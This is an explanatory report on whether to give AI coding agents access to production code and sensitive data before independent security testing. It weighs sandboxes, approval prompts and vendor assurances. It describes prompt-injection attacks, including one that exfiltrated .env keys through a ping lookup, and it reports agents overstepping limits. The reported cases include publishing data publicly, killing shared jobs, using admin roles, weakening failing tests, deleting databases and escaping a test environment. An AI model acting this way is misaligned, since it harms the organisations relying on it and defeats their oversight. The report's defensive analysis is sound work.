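# Whether to use AI coding agents with production code or sensitive data before their security is independently verified

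## What coding agents can reach and what independent verification means

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads code, edits files and runs commands until it has finished a task described in ordinary language. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Older coding assistants suggested the next few lines and read only the file the programmer had open. An agent works across a whole project and acts on the computer where it runs, often with all the access of the developer who started it. It also sends much of what it reads to the company that runs the model. Organisations therefore have to decide how much access to give agents to passwords, private code and live systems, and whether to give it before anyone outside the vendor has tested them.

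A coding agent has two parts: a model and the software around it, which developers call the harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file on its own. The harness turns the model's output into file reads, commands and network requests, and it holds the rules on which of these are allowed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as this surrounding layer, and Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, which does not come from a vendor, gives much the same definition. The split matters for security because a user can swap the model during a session while the harness stays the same, and a test result for one pairing does not necessarily apply to another.

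### One failing test in a payments repository

A hypothetical company processes card payments and keeps its code in a repository, a folder where the program Git saves past versions of the files. An automated test that checks whether a partial refund rounds to the right cent has started to fail. A developer opens a terminal in the folder, starts a coding agent and types "fix the failing refund test".

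The harness begins by assembling a prompt. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, lists what the Codex prompt contains: standing instructions, the tools the model may request, a description of the current permissions, any project instructions, the name of the current folder and, finally, what the developer typed. The harness sends the prompt to the vendor's servers, and the model responds with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them on the developer's laptop, adds the results to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model then requests a search, the text of two source files, an edit and a second test run. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the developer instead of another request.

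So the agent sends code to the vendor in pieces, as the task requires. Bolin explains that Codex resends the full conversation with every request, partly so that OpenAI need not store it between requests. Anything that enters the conversation is sent again with every later request, until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a summary.

Now suppose the test fails because it cannot log in to its database. The agent reads `.env`, a file where many projects keep their settings, along with the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. In this repository, `.env holds` the password for the test database and the live key for the card processor. The team has told Git to ignore the file, so the shared repository has no copy. But OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that AI tools read files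 directly from the disk, even if Git ignores them. Both secrets are now in the prompt, which is sent to the vendor. If the agent is Claude Code, they are also in a plaintext transcript that the harness keeps on the laptop for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

Git history can also contain secrets. If a colleague committed a key to the repository two years ago and deleted it the next day, the key is no longer in the current files but is still in the history, where one ordinary Git command can print it.

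The agent can also reach files outside the folder, because it runs under the user's account. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run any command the developer could run. On this laptop, that gives it access to the login keys and cloud credentials in the developer's home directory, and through them to the servers that accept those keys. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, points out that the agent can also reach every server the machine can. At the payments company, that includes the database of card transactions, which is a production system, meaning one that serves real users or holds real data. Agents that run on a vendor's servers can have a similar reach. Heaton quotes the networking firm Tailscale as saying that the hosted version of Codex could, by default, get to nearly everything on a private network that a customer had joined it to.

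Many teams also connect their agents to tool servers, programs that give the model extra actions through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server might let the agent look up a support ticket or query the payments database. If the server holds the database password, the agent can read customers' records without seeing the password. Agents can also affect the build pipeline, the automated service that tests and releases each change, often using its own secrets. An agent on a developer's laptop doesn't have those secrets, but it can edit the file that defines what the pipeline runs. OWASP lists such files among those that need the closest review because they execute automatically with elevated privileges. Some companies run another agent inside the pipeline to review proposed changes, so it reads text that strangers may have written in the same environment as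 the deployment keys.

Claude Code can undo its file edits because the harness saves a copy of each file first. Anthropic notes that no such undo exists for databases, deployments and other remote systems. The developer can revert a bad change to the rounding code in seconds, but the undo does not reverse a refund that the agent sent to a real card while testing its fix.

### Approval prompts and sandboxes

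An approval prompt is a request for the user's permission before an agent runs a command. A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The operating system, or a container or virtual machine around the agent, enforces those limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes the same distinction for Codex, where the sandbox determines what the agent can do and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

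Approval prompts work only if somebody reads them. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of them, and it suspects that many click through by reflex. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but it is hardly a sign of close reading. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as risky. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. Anthropic says that by default the classifier trusts only the working directory and the remote copies of the repository that the project already lists, and that an organisation has to name any other destination it considers safe. The classifier can still misjudge whether a command is risky.

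Sandboxes differ a good deal in what they cover by default. On a laptop, Codex starts with its sandbox on, so commands can write only to the project folder and temporary directories and have no network access. Claude Code starts with its sandbox off, and turning it on confines only shell commands. Anthropic states that the built-in file tools and local tool servers stay outside the sandbox, and that even sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user lists them for protection. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code notes that a sandbox rule against reading a file stops shell commands from reading it, but the agent's own Read tool follows a separate set of rules. Codex has a similar gap because, according to Bolin, its sandbox does not confine tool servers that the user has added.

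Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a hijacked agent could send login keys to an outsider if it had no network limits, and could break out of the sandbox and regain network access if it had no file limits.

Neither control stops the traffic to the vendor, because a harness that cuts every command off from the network must still send the prompt to the model. An organisation can avoid this by running a model on its own machines, which OWASP advises for classified, regulated or highly sensitive code. Otherwise, exposure depends on what the agent reads and what the vendor promises to do with it. One such promise is zero data retention, under which the vendor still receives code and prompts but undertakes not to store them. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* makes exceptions for legal duties and combating misuse, and the company must switch the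 arrangement on for each eligible customer.

### Three routes to harm

Harm can come from the vendor, an outsider or the agent itself, and evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others.

The vendor may collect more than the task needs, or keep it longer than the customer expects. Fixing the refund test required some error messages and two source files. A harness that uploaded the entire repository with its history would also take the key that the colleague deleted two years ago, and the developer might see nothing unusual on the screen. This is the route at issue with Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. Testers can check for over-collection by planting a canary, a unique fake value, in a file such as `.env` and searching for it in the traffic that leaves the machine. They can't tell from that traffic what the vendor kept.

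An outsider may manipulate the agent through the text it reads. The model receives the developer's request and the contents of every file it reads as one stream, with no reliable mark of which parts carry authority. An attacker can put instructions in that material and get the agent to follow them, which is called prompt injection. At the payments company, the instructions could be in a customer's bug report or a library's release notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and two security groups, describes how such an attack worked on Claude Code. The attacker hid a prompt in a code file that made the agent read keys from `.env` and then run `ping`, a common network command that the harness allowed without approval at the time. The address it looked up contained the stolen keys, so the lookup itself delivered them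 to the attacker.

The agent may also do damage when nobody has interfered with it. Anthropic describes three such attempts from its internal use, and says the classifier stopped all of them. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster where other people's training jobs were running. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

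Insecure generated code belongs with these errors. OWASP warns of outdated packages with known vulnerabilities, package names that the model has invented, and agents that delete or weaken a failing test so that the suite passes. Deleting or weakening the test would be the easiest way to deal with the refund bug, and the pipeline would then release the rounding error with all remaining tests passing. An attacker can later register an invented package name and fill it with malware, but this case still counts as an error rather than manipulation because the agent's own mistake created the opening.

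*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security limits should hold whatever the cause of a forbidden action, whether manipulation, model error or aims at odds with the user's. This is persuasive for attacks by outsiders and for the agent's own errors, because a database that refuses the agent's login is safe from both. Such limits help less against over-collection by the vendor, which usually writes the harness that sends the data.

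### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence about an agent's security is the vendor's own statement. Anthropic writes, for example, that the operational metrics Claude Code reports contain no code or file paths. The claim is specific, and Anthropic would have much to lose if it were false, but readers have only the company's word for it. An auditor's certificate is stronger evidence because an outsider has checked that the company follows a set of stated procedures. Such an audit mostly covers the company's controls and need not include an attack on the agent.

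Commissioned tests come closer to independent verification. Anthropic had an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex, and did not see the scenarios beforehand. By Anthropic's account, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. This is a serious result, but the 720 attempts cover only 72 different scenarios. If 4% of all such scenarios could defeat the agent, a random sample of 72 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. Both agents also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the safeguards in the vendors' own. Anthropic published the figures in its announcement of the product change they supported.

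The same announcement reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

The strongest form of independent verification is a published test that others have repeated. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide much of the information needed to repeat their test. They name the versions they tested, Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102. They prepared 314 malicious instructions and, for each run, planted one in a file of coding rules that the agent loads. Then they gave the agent an ordinary task in one of five real codebases and recorded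 the commands it executed. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Those versions date from mid-2025, so the percentages do not describe the products now on sale, but anyone can run the same procedure on a newer release.

In the rest of this report, independent verification means testing by a party the vendor does not control, using a published method that others can repeat. Actual repetition strengthens the evidence but is not required. Anything the vendor supplies or commissions, including the Trajectory Labs and Apollo tests, is vendor assurance. A careful commissioned test may be worth more than a sloppy outside one, but a vendor that controls the testing can also control which weaknesses anyone looks for and which results anyone sees. An agent is verified only if it has passed independent testing in the version the organisation means to use and on the route to harm that worries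 the organisation. Liu and colleagues tested agents independently, but the agents did badly, so the testing did not verify them.

### The question and three answers to it

Whether an organisation should give a coding agent access before it has passed an independent test of that kind may differ for secrets, private code and live systems. A company can replace a leaked password within an hour if it notices the leak. It cannot take back leaked source code, although much source code is of little use to anyone else. An agent with access to a live system could damage it as well as disclose data, and Anthropic itself still recommends that people review Claude's actions on high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In practice, organisations tend to grant the three kinds of access together. At the payments company, the live key was in the same folder as the code, so the developer who shared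 the code also shared the key without deciding to.

Some people think no coding agent should have access to production code or sensitive data until independent testers have verified its security. Others would use agents now, but only within limits that hold even if the model misbehaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a similar approach, treating the model as an untrusted component. A third group would adopt agents now on the vendors' assurances, arguing that companies already accept contracts, certificates and commissioned tests for other software that handles their data.

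## The case for waiting until the tool has been verified

People who favour waiting would let a coding agent fix the refund test in a copy of the repository that holds no live keys. They would keep it away from the card processor, the customer database and the secrets that open them until independent testers had examined it. In its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

1. If a secret leaks or an agent deletes a record, the organisation may never recover what it lost.
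2. A buyer cannot see everything the agent and its vendor do, so it cannot rule out such a loss by itself.
3. Independent testers can find faults that the buyer would miss.
4. The organisation can use the agent for low-risk work in the meantime, so waiting costs it little.
5. If buyers withhold sensitive access, vendors have a reason to submit to testing, so the wait will end.

On this argument, the organisation should withhold sensitive access until the agent has passed an independent test. This depends on outside tests finding faults that the buyer would miss, since otherwise there would be no point in waiting for them.

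### Irreversible losses

The payments company can replace a leaked key, but it can't undo the exposure of its customers' card records, or restore a deleted ledger if the agent could also reach the backups. An article in Lawfare mentions an AI coding assistant that wiped a company's database. Smaller losses can be hard to reverse too. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had altered gym bookings without approval. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a place, and could not undo the change.

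How much irreversibility supports waiting depends on what the agent could lose. Suppose access to the live card system would save the payments company $20,000 a month, and a leak of customers' records would cost it $10 million. Waiting is the better choice if the agent has more than a one in 500 chance of causing such a leak each month. If access to the test database saved the same amount and replacing its password cost $500, the agent would have to leak the password more than forty times a month before waiting became the better choice. These figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that irreversibility is a good argument for withholding only some kinds of access. The company also has little idea how likely a leak is in any month if outsiders have not tested the agent.

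### Hidden behaviour and company bans

Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, put Anthropic's Claude Code on its list of high-risk software and told staff to stop using it from 10 July 2026, after outsiders found hidden code in it. According to Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic's Claude Code*, security researchers reported on Reddit and GitHub that the tool looked for signs of a user in China, such as the computer's time zone, and passed them to Anthropic in hidden messages. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said this was an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on another model's outputs.

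The code had run for roughly three months before those reports, which is good evidence that buyers may not know what an agent sends. But the people who found it did not need Anthropic's permission, because the harness runs on the user's computer, where a skilled outsider can reverse-engineer it. Independent testers and buyers both have a much harder time checking what happens on the vendor's servers.

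The same episode only weakly supports the idea that withholding access pressures vendors. Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations* dates Shihipar's promise to remove the code to 1 July, two days before AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) appeared. Publicity seems to have influenced Anthropic more than lost business did, and Shihipar said the company had already been meaning to remove the code. Anthropic probably had few sales to lose, since it does not officially offer its products in China. Alibaba also had other motives. Anthropic had accused it of distillation in June, and Alibaba directed its staff to Qoder, its own coding agent.

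Other companies have restricted agents for reasons that a security test would not address. Engineers in Meta's Applied AI team reportedly need approval to use Claude Code or Codex. Business Today's *Meta restricts employee access to Anthropic Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex* attributes this to fears that Meta's own systems might absorb knowledge from rivals' models, though Meta has not confirmed the report. JPMorgan restricted Anthropic's tools in Hong Kong because of licence terms, according to Dagens PS's *AI-förbud sprider sig bland techjättarna*. Microsoft is reportedly moving developers from Claude Code to its own product, mainly to cut costs and consolidate tools, according to ABP Live's *Alibaba Employees Can No Longer Use Claude Code. Here's Why*.

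NDTV's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes guidance from October 2026 that largely limits Claude Code and GitHub's tools to engineers, after bankers and traders had used them for months. Goldman cited risk as well as productivity. But engineers probably have more access to production systems than traders do, so the bank has left the agents with the staff who could expose the most. A bank waiting for verification would restrict agents by system and data, whatever the user's job. Goldman seems to be relying on skilled supervision instead.

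Even companies that use agents commonly refuse them unlimited access. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* reports a survey of chief financial officers at firms that use or are piloting agents. None would allow full system access, while 43% would allow moderate access with human approval. Human approval is a much easier condition to meet than an independent test, and a vendor can satisfy it without letting any outsider examine its product.

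### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The most authoritative official support for caution is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published at the start of May 2026. The directorate wrote it with agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, namely CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers all agents built on language models, including coding agents, although none of its example scenarios involves one.

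The agencies group the dangers into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. In their example, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and gains the agent's access to financial systems. The attacker can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. Design and configuration risks include checking an agent's permissions once at start-up instead of at every request. Behaviour risks include an agent disabling security updates because its goal is to keep a system running without restarts. Structural risks come from connecting agents and tools so closely that one error spreads through them all. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to work out afterwards which component caused a loss.

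The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, the minimum privileges for its task and credentials that expire when the job is done. They want a person to approve any action where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval. At the payments company, the developer ran the agent under a personal account with the live card key in the same folder, which goes against most of this advice.

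The agencies leave most of the testing they recommend to developers, vendors and operators. These groups should attack their own agents, try them in a sandbox before production and repeat the evaluations with different tools and levels of autonomy. For third-party components, the agencies advise keeping a trusted registry and allowing only approved tools and versions "that are regularly verified as secure", but they don't say who should verify them. They also recommend regular third-party reviews of "privileged architectures", apparently meaning systems in which agents hold extensive privileges. These reviews are as close as the agencies come to recommending outside testing, and they don't make access depend on the result.

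An appendix lists prerequisites for organisations to meet before they implement agents, but it does not call for an outside test. Most of the prerequisites are familiar security measures, such as sandboxing, strong authentication and a tested incident response plan. A much more demanding one is that owners should add only components that they fully understand and whose risks, including external effects, they accept. Taken literally, this would rule out any agent whose model runs on a vendor's servers, along with much ordinary commercial software.

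The Australian agency covers software development in a separate manual, whose rules for software developers have applied to AI as well as to people since June 2026, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. The September edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) requires organisations to separate development from production and to change software only in development environments. They may use production data elsewhere only if the other environment is at least as secure. They must also scan for secrets and block them from the repository. One control bars organisations from using developers who lack the security skills for a task, but it sets no test for whether an AI has them. A payments company that followed these rules would keep the live card key out of the developer's folder whether or not anyone had tested the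 agent.

### Whether agents may move beyond low-risk work

The agencies' wording varies on this point. In the introduction to the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which Cybersecurity Dive quoted. CISA's press release, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, advises organisations to begin with such tasks. MeriTalk, in *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption*, took this to mean that organisations could expand to more critical applications later. The bulletin that CISA (2026) sent subscribers on 1 May does not mention low-risk tasks.

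The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice on 24 July about an OpenAI test in which AI models broke out of their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards it normally applies. The agency still encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses. Its August notice, prompted by the gym booking, gave stricter advice, but it was addressed to individuals rather than organisations.

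| Text | Advice | What the payments company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, introduction | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Keep agents off the live card system |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, conclusion | Deploy in steps, beginning with low-risk tasks | Grant live access later, with continuous assessment |
| CISA's press release, in HSToday | Begin with low-risk, non-sensitive uses | Grant live access later, on no stated condition |
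| CISA, bulletin of 1 May | Do not grant broad or unrestricted access | Grant narrow live access now, with oversight |
| Australian Signals Directorate, 24 July | Begin with lower-risk uses and expand as assurance matures | Grant live access once it has enough confidence |
| Australian Signals Directorate, 11 August | Individuals should restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | No change, since the advice is for individuals |

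A permanent restriction to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the joint guidance. If agents never did sensitive work, organisations would not need the advice on temporary credentials for high-impact actions, or on human approval before an agent deletes critical records. The agencies also recommend phased deployment with gradually increasing access, and the NSA (2026) summarised their position as incremental deployment. The agencies probably mean that organisations should keep to low-risk work for now and expand as they gain confidence. This is much less strict than the sentence with "only" in it suggests, although a cautious organisation could reasonably follow that sentence as written.

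Both versions also have a practical weakness because they classify tasks. Fixing a failing refund test sounds low-risk, but it gave the agent a live key. A low-risk label is reliable only if the organisation also limits what the agent can reach.

### Mature standards or an independent test

None of these texts makes independent verification the condition for wider access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". That condition applies to the whole field, whereas independent verification concerns a particular agent. The current version of Codex could pass a university's tests next month while the field still had no agreed standards, and good standards could exist for years before anyone outside the vendor tested a given agent against them.

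The agencies write that existing evaluations only partly reflect real use and that minor changes in wording can alter their results. They say these limits can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", and add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. If this is right, a pass is weaker evidence of security than supporters of waiting need. Outside testers can still find faults that a buyer would miss, because finding a fault is much easier than showing that there are none. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to refuse access after a failed test, but only a moderate reason to grant it after a pass.

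The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has used harsher language. According to Computer Weekly, its senior technical staff wrote in March 2026 that vibe coding, which means letting AI write software with little or no human review, poses an "intolerable risk" for many organisations as things stand. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* identifies the writer as Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, and reports that he also saw "glimpses of a new paradigm" in vibe coding. He is more concerned about the code that AI tools produce than about what they can access. The centre's head asked for tools whose makers design and train them from the outset not to introduce vulnerabilities, which is again a demand on vendors rather than a call for outside tests.

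Digital Watch's *Australia's ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence* reports that the Australian agency wants organisations to assess AI and cyber security vendors against criteria such as human oversight, resilience and data protection. A buyer's assessment could be thorough, and the vendor does not control it. But nobody else can repeat the assessment if the buyer keeps the method private, and a small payments company may not have the staff to do one well.

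An organisation that wanted independent verification would need a more specific rule, including what result counts as a pass. The official texts above contain no such rule, and the press reports on Alibaba, Goldman and the others don't mention one either. All of these bodies support restricting agents in some way, but these sources don't show that any of them requires an outside test first.

### Waiting for a test that may never come

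The most serious practical objection to waiting is that nobody is responsible for running the test. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software-based products to assess risks and provide security updates, and according to Lawfare, the United States has no general equivalent. Under either system, an organisation could wait for a test that no one plans to carry out. Supporters of waiting can reply that testers don't need an official mandate. Liu and colleagues tested Cursor and Copilot without one, and a group of buyers could pay a laboratory to repeat the work on current versions. This is a fair reply, but volunteers choose which products they test, and a result may no longer apply once the vendor releases an update.

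Waiting with no end date can also turn into a permanent ban. The length of the wait wouldn't matter if the benefits and risks stayed the same. In the invented example above, the company gives up $20,000 and avoids the same risk every month, so if it is right to wait for one month, it is right to wait for twelve. With agents, though, both are likely to change. A more sensible policy would name the test that would satisfy the organisation and set a date for reconsidering the decision even if nobody has run the test.

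Goldman's earlier ban on ChatGPT suggests that a pause need not do a company much harm. In Mint's *Goldman Sachs deploys its first generative AI tool across the firm*, the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said that keeping AI on one internal platform may have slowed the bank at first but sped it up later. He was judging his own policy, so his account deserves some caution. Goldman also ended its pause by building its own controls, and the article does not mention an outside test.

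Staff may also use agents without permission. A ban could then leave the organisation worse off, with an agent running with a developer's full access on a personal account that no company contract covers. OWASP reports that many developers already let agents act without approving each step. Outlook Business describes developers in China who went as far as setting up servers in the United States to get round Anthropic's restrictions, though employees may take an employer's rules more seriously than a vendor's.

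Supporters of waiting reasonably reply that an organisation could withhold only sensitive access, which would give developers an approved agent for ordinary work and less reason to hide another one. The organisation can also remove live keys from developers' machines, which protects those keys from approved and unapproved agents alike. But removing the keys would protect them just as well if nobody ever tested the agent.

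Finally, waiting may carry its own security risks. UNSW's *The security risks of not adopting AI and secure open source* (2026), written about Australia's defence organisation, argues that attackers now exploit flaws within days or even hours, and that defenders need AI-assisted development to keep up. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also says that defenders will keep their advantage only if they adopt AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities at least as quickly as attackers do. However, iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government has told its agencies they can stay protected without the most advanced models and should fix basic weaknesses first.

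An organisation could still do most of this defensive work while waiting for verification, because an agent can search a copy of the code for flaws without live credentials. But the vendor would still receive the code, so an organisation that considers its private code sensitive would have to give up the search too, or run a model on its own machines. Waiting would then have greater drawbacks than the argument assumes.

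## The case for using agents now inside enforced limits

Like those who would wait, people who favour enforced limits accept that a buyer cannot know what an agent will do, but they think the buyer can manage without knowing. The payments company can't inspect the model, but it can check whether a container on its own machine holds the live card key and whether a program inside that container can reach the customer database. If neither is true, the company has ruled out its worst losses, even if no outsider ever tests the agent.

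*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to an ordinary program running under an operating system. The operating system grants or refuses each request according to a written policy, without trying to determine whether the program is trustworthy. The reference monitor is the part that checks each request, and the trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for those checks to hold. For a coding agent, that base includes the operating system, the sandbox and the policy, but not the model.

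The paper gives two reasons for not relying on the model to enforce limits. First, persistent attackers have kept getting past defences that train a model to ignore planted instructions. Second, a model may behave differently when someone rewords a request slightly, so good behaviour in one case is weak evidence about the next. A rule that blocks a network address works whatever text the model produces. Enforced limits also have an advantage over independent test results, which may no longer apply after the vendor updates the agent, whereas a container without the live key will still lack it.

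The paper's eleven case studies of real attacks give the approach some support. In all eleven, information reached a place it should not have, and in at least six the agent had more access than its task required. The researchers chose the cases themselves, so the proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general.

This argument works even with imperfect limits, as long as they reduce the worst likely loss to one the organisation can bear. At the payments company, an agent confined to the test database could leak a password that is easy to replace, but not the customers' records.

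### How each limit works

According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a coding agent needs a network connection, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and can do harm through each. Most limits restrict one of the three.

A container or virtual machine gives the agent its own file system, and the organisation decides what to copy into it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends restricting which files the agent can see and withholding credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. If nobody copies a secret in, the agent can't read it there, whether through manipulation or by mistake, and the harness can't send it to the vendor. This only works if the whole agent runs inside the container or virtual machine. Anthropic notes that a container also encloses the file tools and tool servers, which Claude Code's own sandbox does not. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory,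 tells its staff to start autonomous runs from a clean copy of the file system so that an attacker's changes do not persist.

A proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, can enforce a list of permitted network addresses. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues built one for their study of coding agents, *Permission Denied* (2026). It allows connections only to 205 domains that developers commonly need and to the agent's own vendor. The agent runs under an account that can't change or bypass the proxy. Such a list can stop a manipulated agent from sending files to an attacker's server, but it must also cover name lookups, because the `ping` attack on Claude Code sent the stolen keys in a lookup. Anthropic warns that an agent with any outgoing connection can still leak what it can read. For example, an attacker might have an account on a permitted code-sharing site.

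Some tasks need a credential, if only to fetch the repository. OWASP advises issuing temporary ones for the current task in place of the developer's own, so a thief might get only an hour's access to one repository. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents, the agents never receive raw keys because the system handles credentials at the network boundary. A proxy can do this by adding the key to a request after it leaves the agent's environment. The agent can't leak a key it has never held, but it can still do whatever the key permits, such as issuing refunds.

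A test copy with synthetic data has the same structure as the real database but contains invented customers and payments. If an agent deletes or leaks these records, the company loses little. The vendor also receives no real records, so this is one of the few limits that help against over-collection. However, some faults appear only in real data, and developers would have to investigate those without the agent.

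Protected branches let an agent propose a fix but not release it. A branch is a separate line of changes in a repository, and the service that hosts the repository can refuse changes to an important branch until they pass the tests and a second person approves them. However, the pipeline may run the agent's edited files on the next push, before anyone has reviewed them, so the company has to keep secrets out of pipeline runs on unapproved branches. OWASP warns that reviewers tend to look at the change they asked for and miss edits elsewhere, and it suggests naming specific reviewers for sensitive files.

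Human approval reliably prevents an irreversible act only if the system that carries out the act requires that approval. If a card processor accepts refunds from the agent's key alone, a fault in the harness could let a refund through without any prompt. Requiring a second login that the agent doesn't have ensures that a person takes part. Approvals should also be rare. The AWS framework *Balancing speed and safety* warns that people start approving by reflex when they are asked to approve every change. A developer will probably think harder about one live refund a week than about the fortieth test command of the day.

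Backups are needed in case the other limits fail. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) cites reports of agents deleting production databases. An agent could delete the backup too if the same credentials give access to both, so the backup should belong to a separate account that nobody uses on the agent's machine. Backups can restore deleted or corrupted data, but they can't undo the disclosure of sensitive data.

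An organisation can test many of these limits without the vendor's help. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues attempt the forbidden actions, then try to get round the restrictions, for example by using an IP address instead of a domain name. They also check that permitted actions still work. If a required check fails, the agent doesn't start. The payments company could script similar checks and run them every morning.

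### The payments repository before and after

Suppose the developer now runs the agent in a container. The container holds the current version of the code without its history, a test database of invented customers, and a token that can propose changes to this one repository. The proxy allows connections to the model vendor, the repository host and the company's store of approved software packages.

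| What the agent might reach | On the developer's laptop | Inside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Live card key in `.env` | Can read it and send real refunds | Absent, since `.env` holds only a test password |
| Old key in Git history | Can print it with one command | Absent, since the copy has no history |
| Login keys and cloud credentials | Can read them in the home directory | Absent |
| Database of card transactions | Can connect with the developer's access | Cannot connect |
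| Released code and build pipeline | Can edit both, and release changes if the developer can | Can propose changes, which a second person must approve |
| Backups | Can delete them if the developer can | Has no access to the backup account |
| Source code | Can send it to any address | Can send it to the vendor and other permitted addresses |

An attacker could still hide instructions in a customer's bug report, and the agent might follow them. But if the agent read `.env`, it would find a password for a database of made-up people. If it wiped that database by mistake, the developer would reload it.

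The last row improves least. The agent needs the source code to do the job, and both the vendor and the repository host are on the permitted list. The reviewer might also approve a fix from the agent that contains a subtle rounding error or weakens the test. The limits protect the company's keys and records much better than they protect the code or its quality.

### What published rules allow for production code

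Several organisations have published rules that let agents work on production code if people review the result. These organisations rely on that review and on containment rather than on an outside test of the agent.

Berkeley Lab is the strictest about autonomy. For production code, security-sensitive changes and anything involving credentials, it wants the developer to accept each edit by hand. For scratch work and new experiments, agents may edit freely within a limited folder. Fully autonomous runs must take place in a sandbox with a short-lived token, restricted network access and none of the user's own keys. Berkeley Lab doesn't say whether an agent in such a sandbox could work on production code if someone reviewed all its edits at the end. On a strict reading it could not, and the developer would lose much of the time an agent saves.

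OWASP would allow the use of agents within enforced limits, because it asks for human approval before a change is merged into the main version of the code. It also says that a named person must own each change and be responsible for its security, and that agents must not get production credentials or deployment keys from the development environment.

*Security*, from the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), requires AI-written code to pass the same checks as human-written code, with a second reviewer for security-critical parts. Defra says prompt injection "cannot be fully fixed", so a person must approve anything that writes to a database, runs a command or merges code. Taken literally, this rule would require an agent to get permission for every test it runs.

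Defra also restricts the data that agents can use. Its *Keeping data safe* says staff should by default use AI only with material classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest of the UK government's three security levels. Personal data and material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE require specific tools and approvals. *Working with AI agents*, Defra's page for teams that build agents, says an agent should never hold credentials and should access only the data its user may see. Limiting an agent to its user's access offers little protection at the payments company, where the developer can see the card transactions. Defra also tells staff to turn on privacy settings that prevent AI providers from storing their code, so part of its policy depends on providers honoring those settings.

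The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* likewise requires a person to review and approve AI-assisted work before it reaches production, and it permits only approved tools.

AWS, which sells a coding agent called Kiro, leaves the most room for automation. It recommends human approval for most changes, once after the security scans and again before release, but thinks automated checks might be enough for low-risk changes as tools improve. AWS has a commercial interest in lighter review, although its point about reflexive approval applies to any organisation. It also suggests that automated review use a different model from the one that wrote the code, because two sessions of the same model may miss the same problems.

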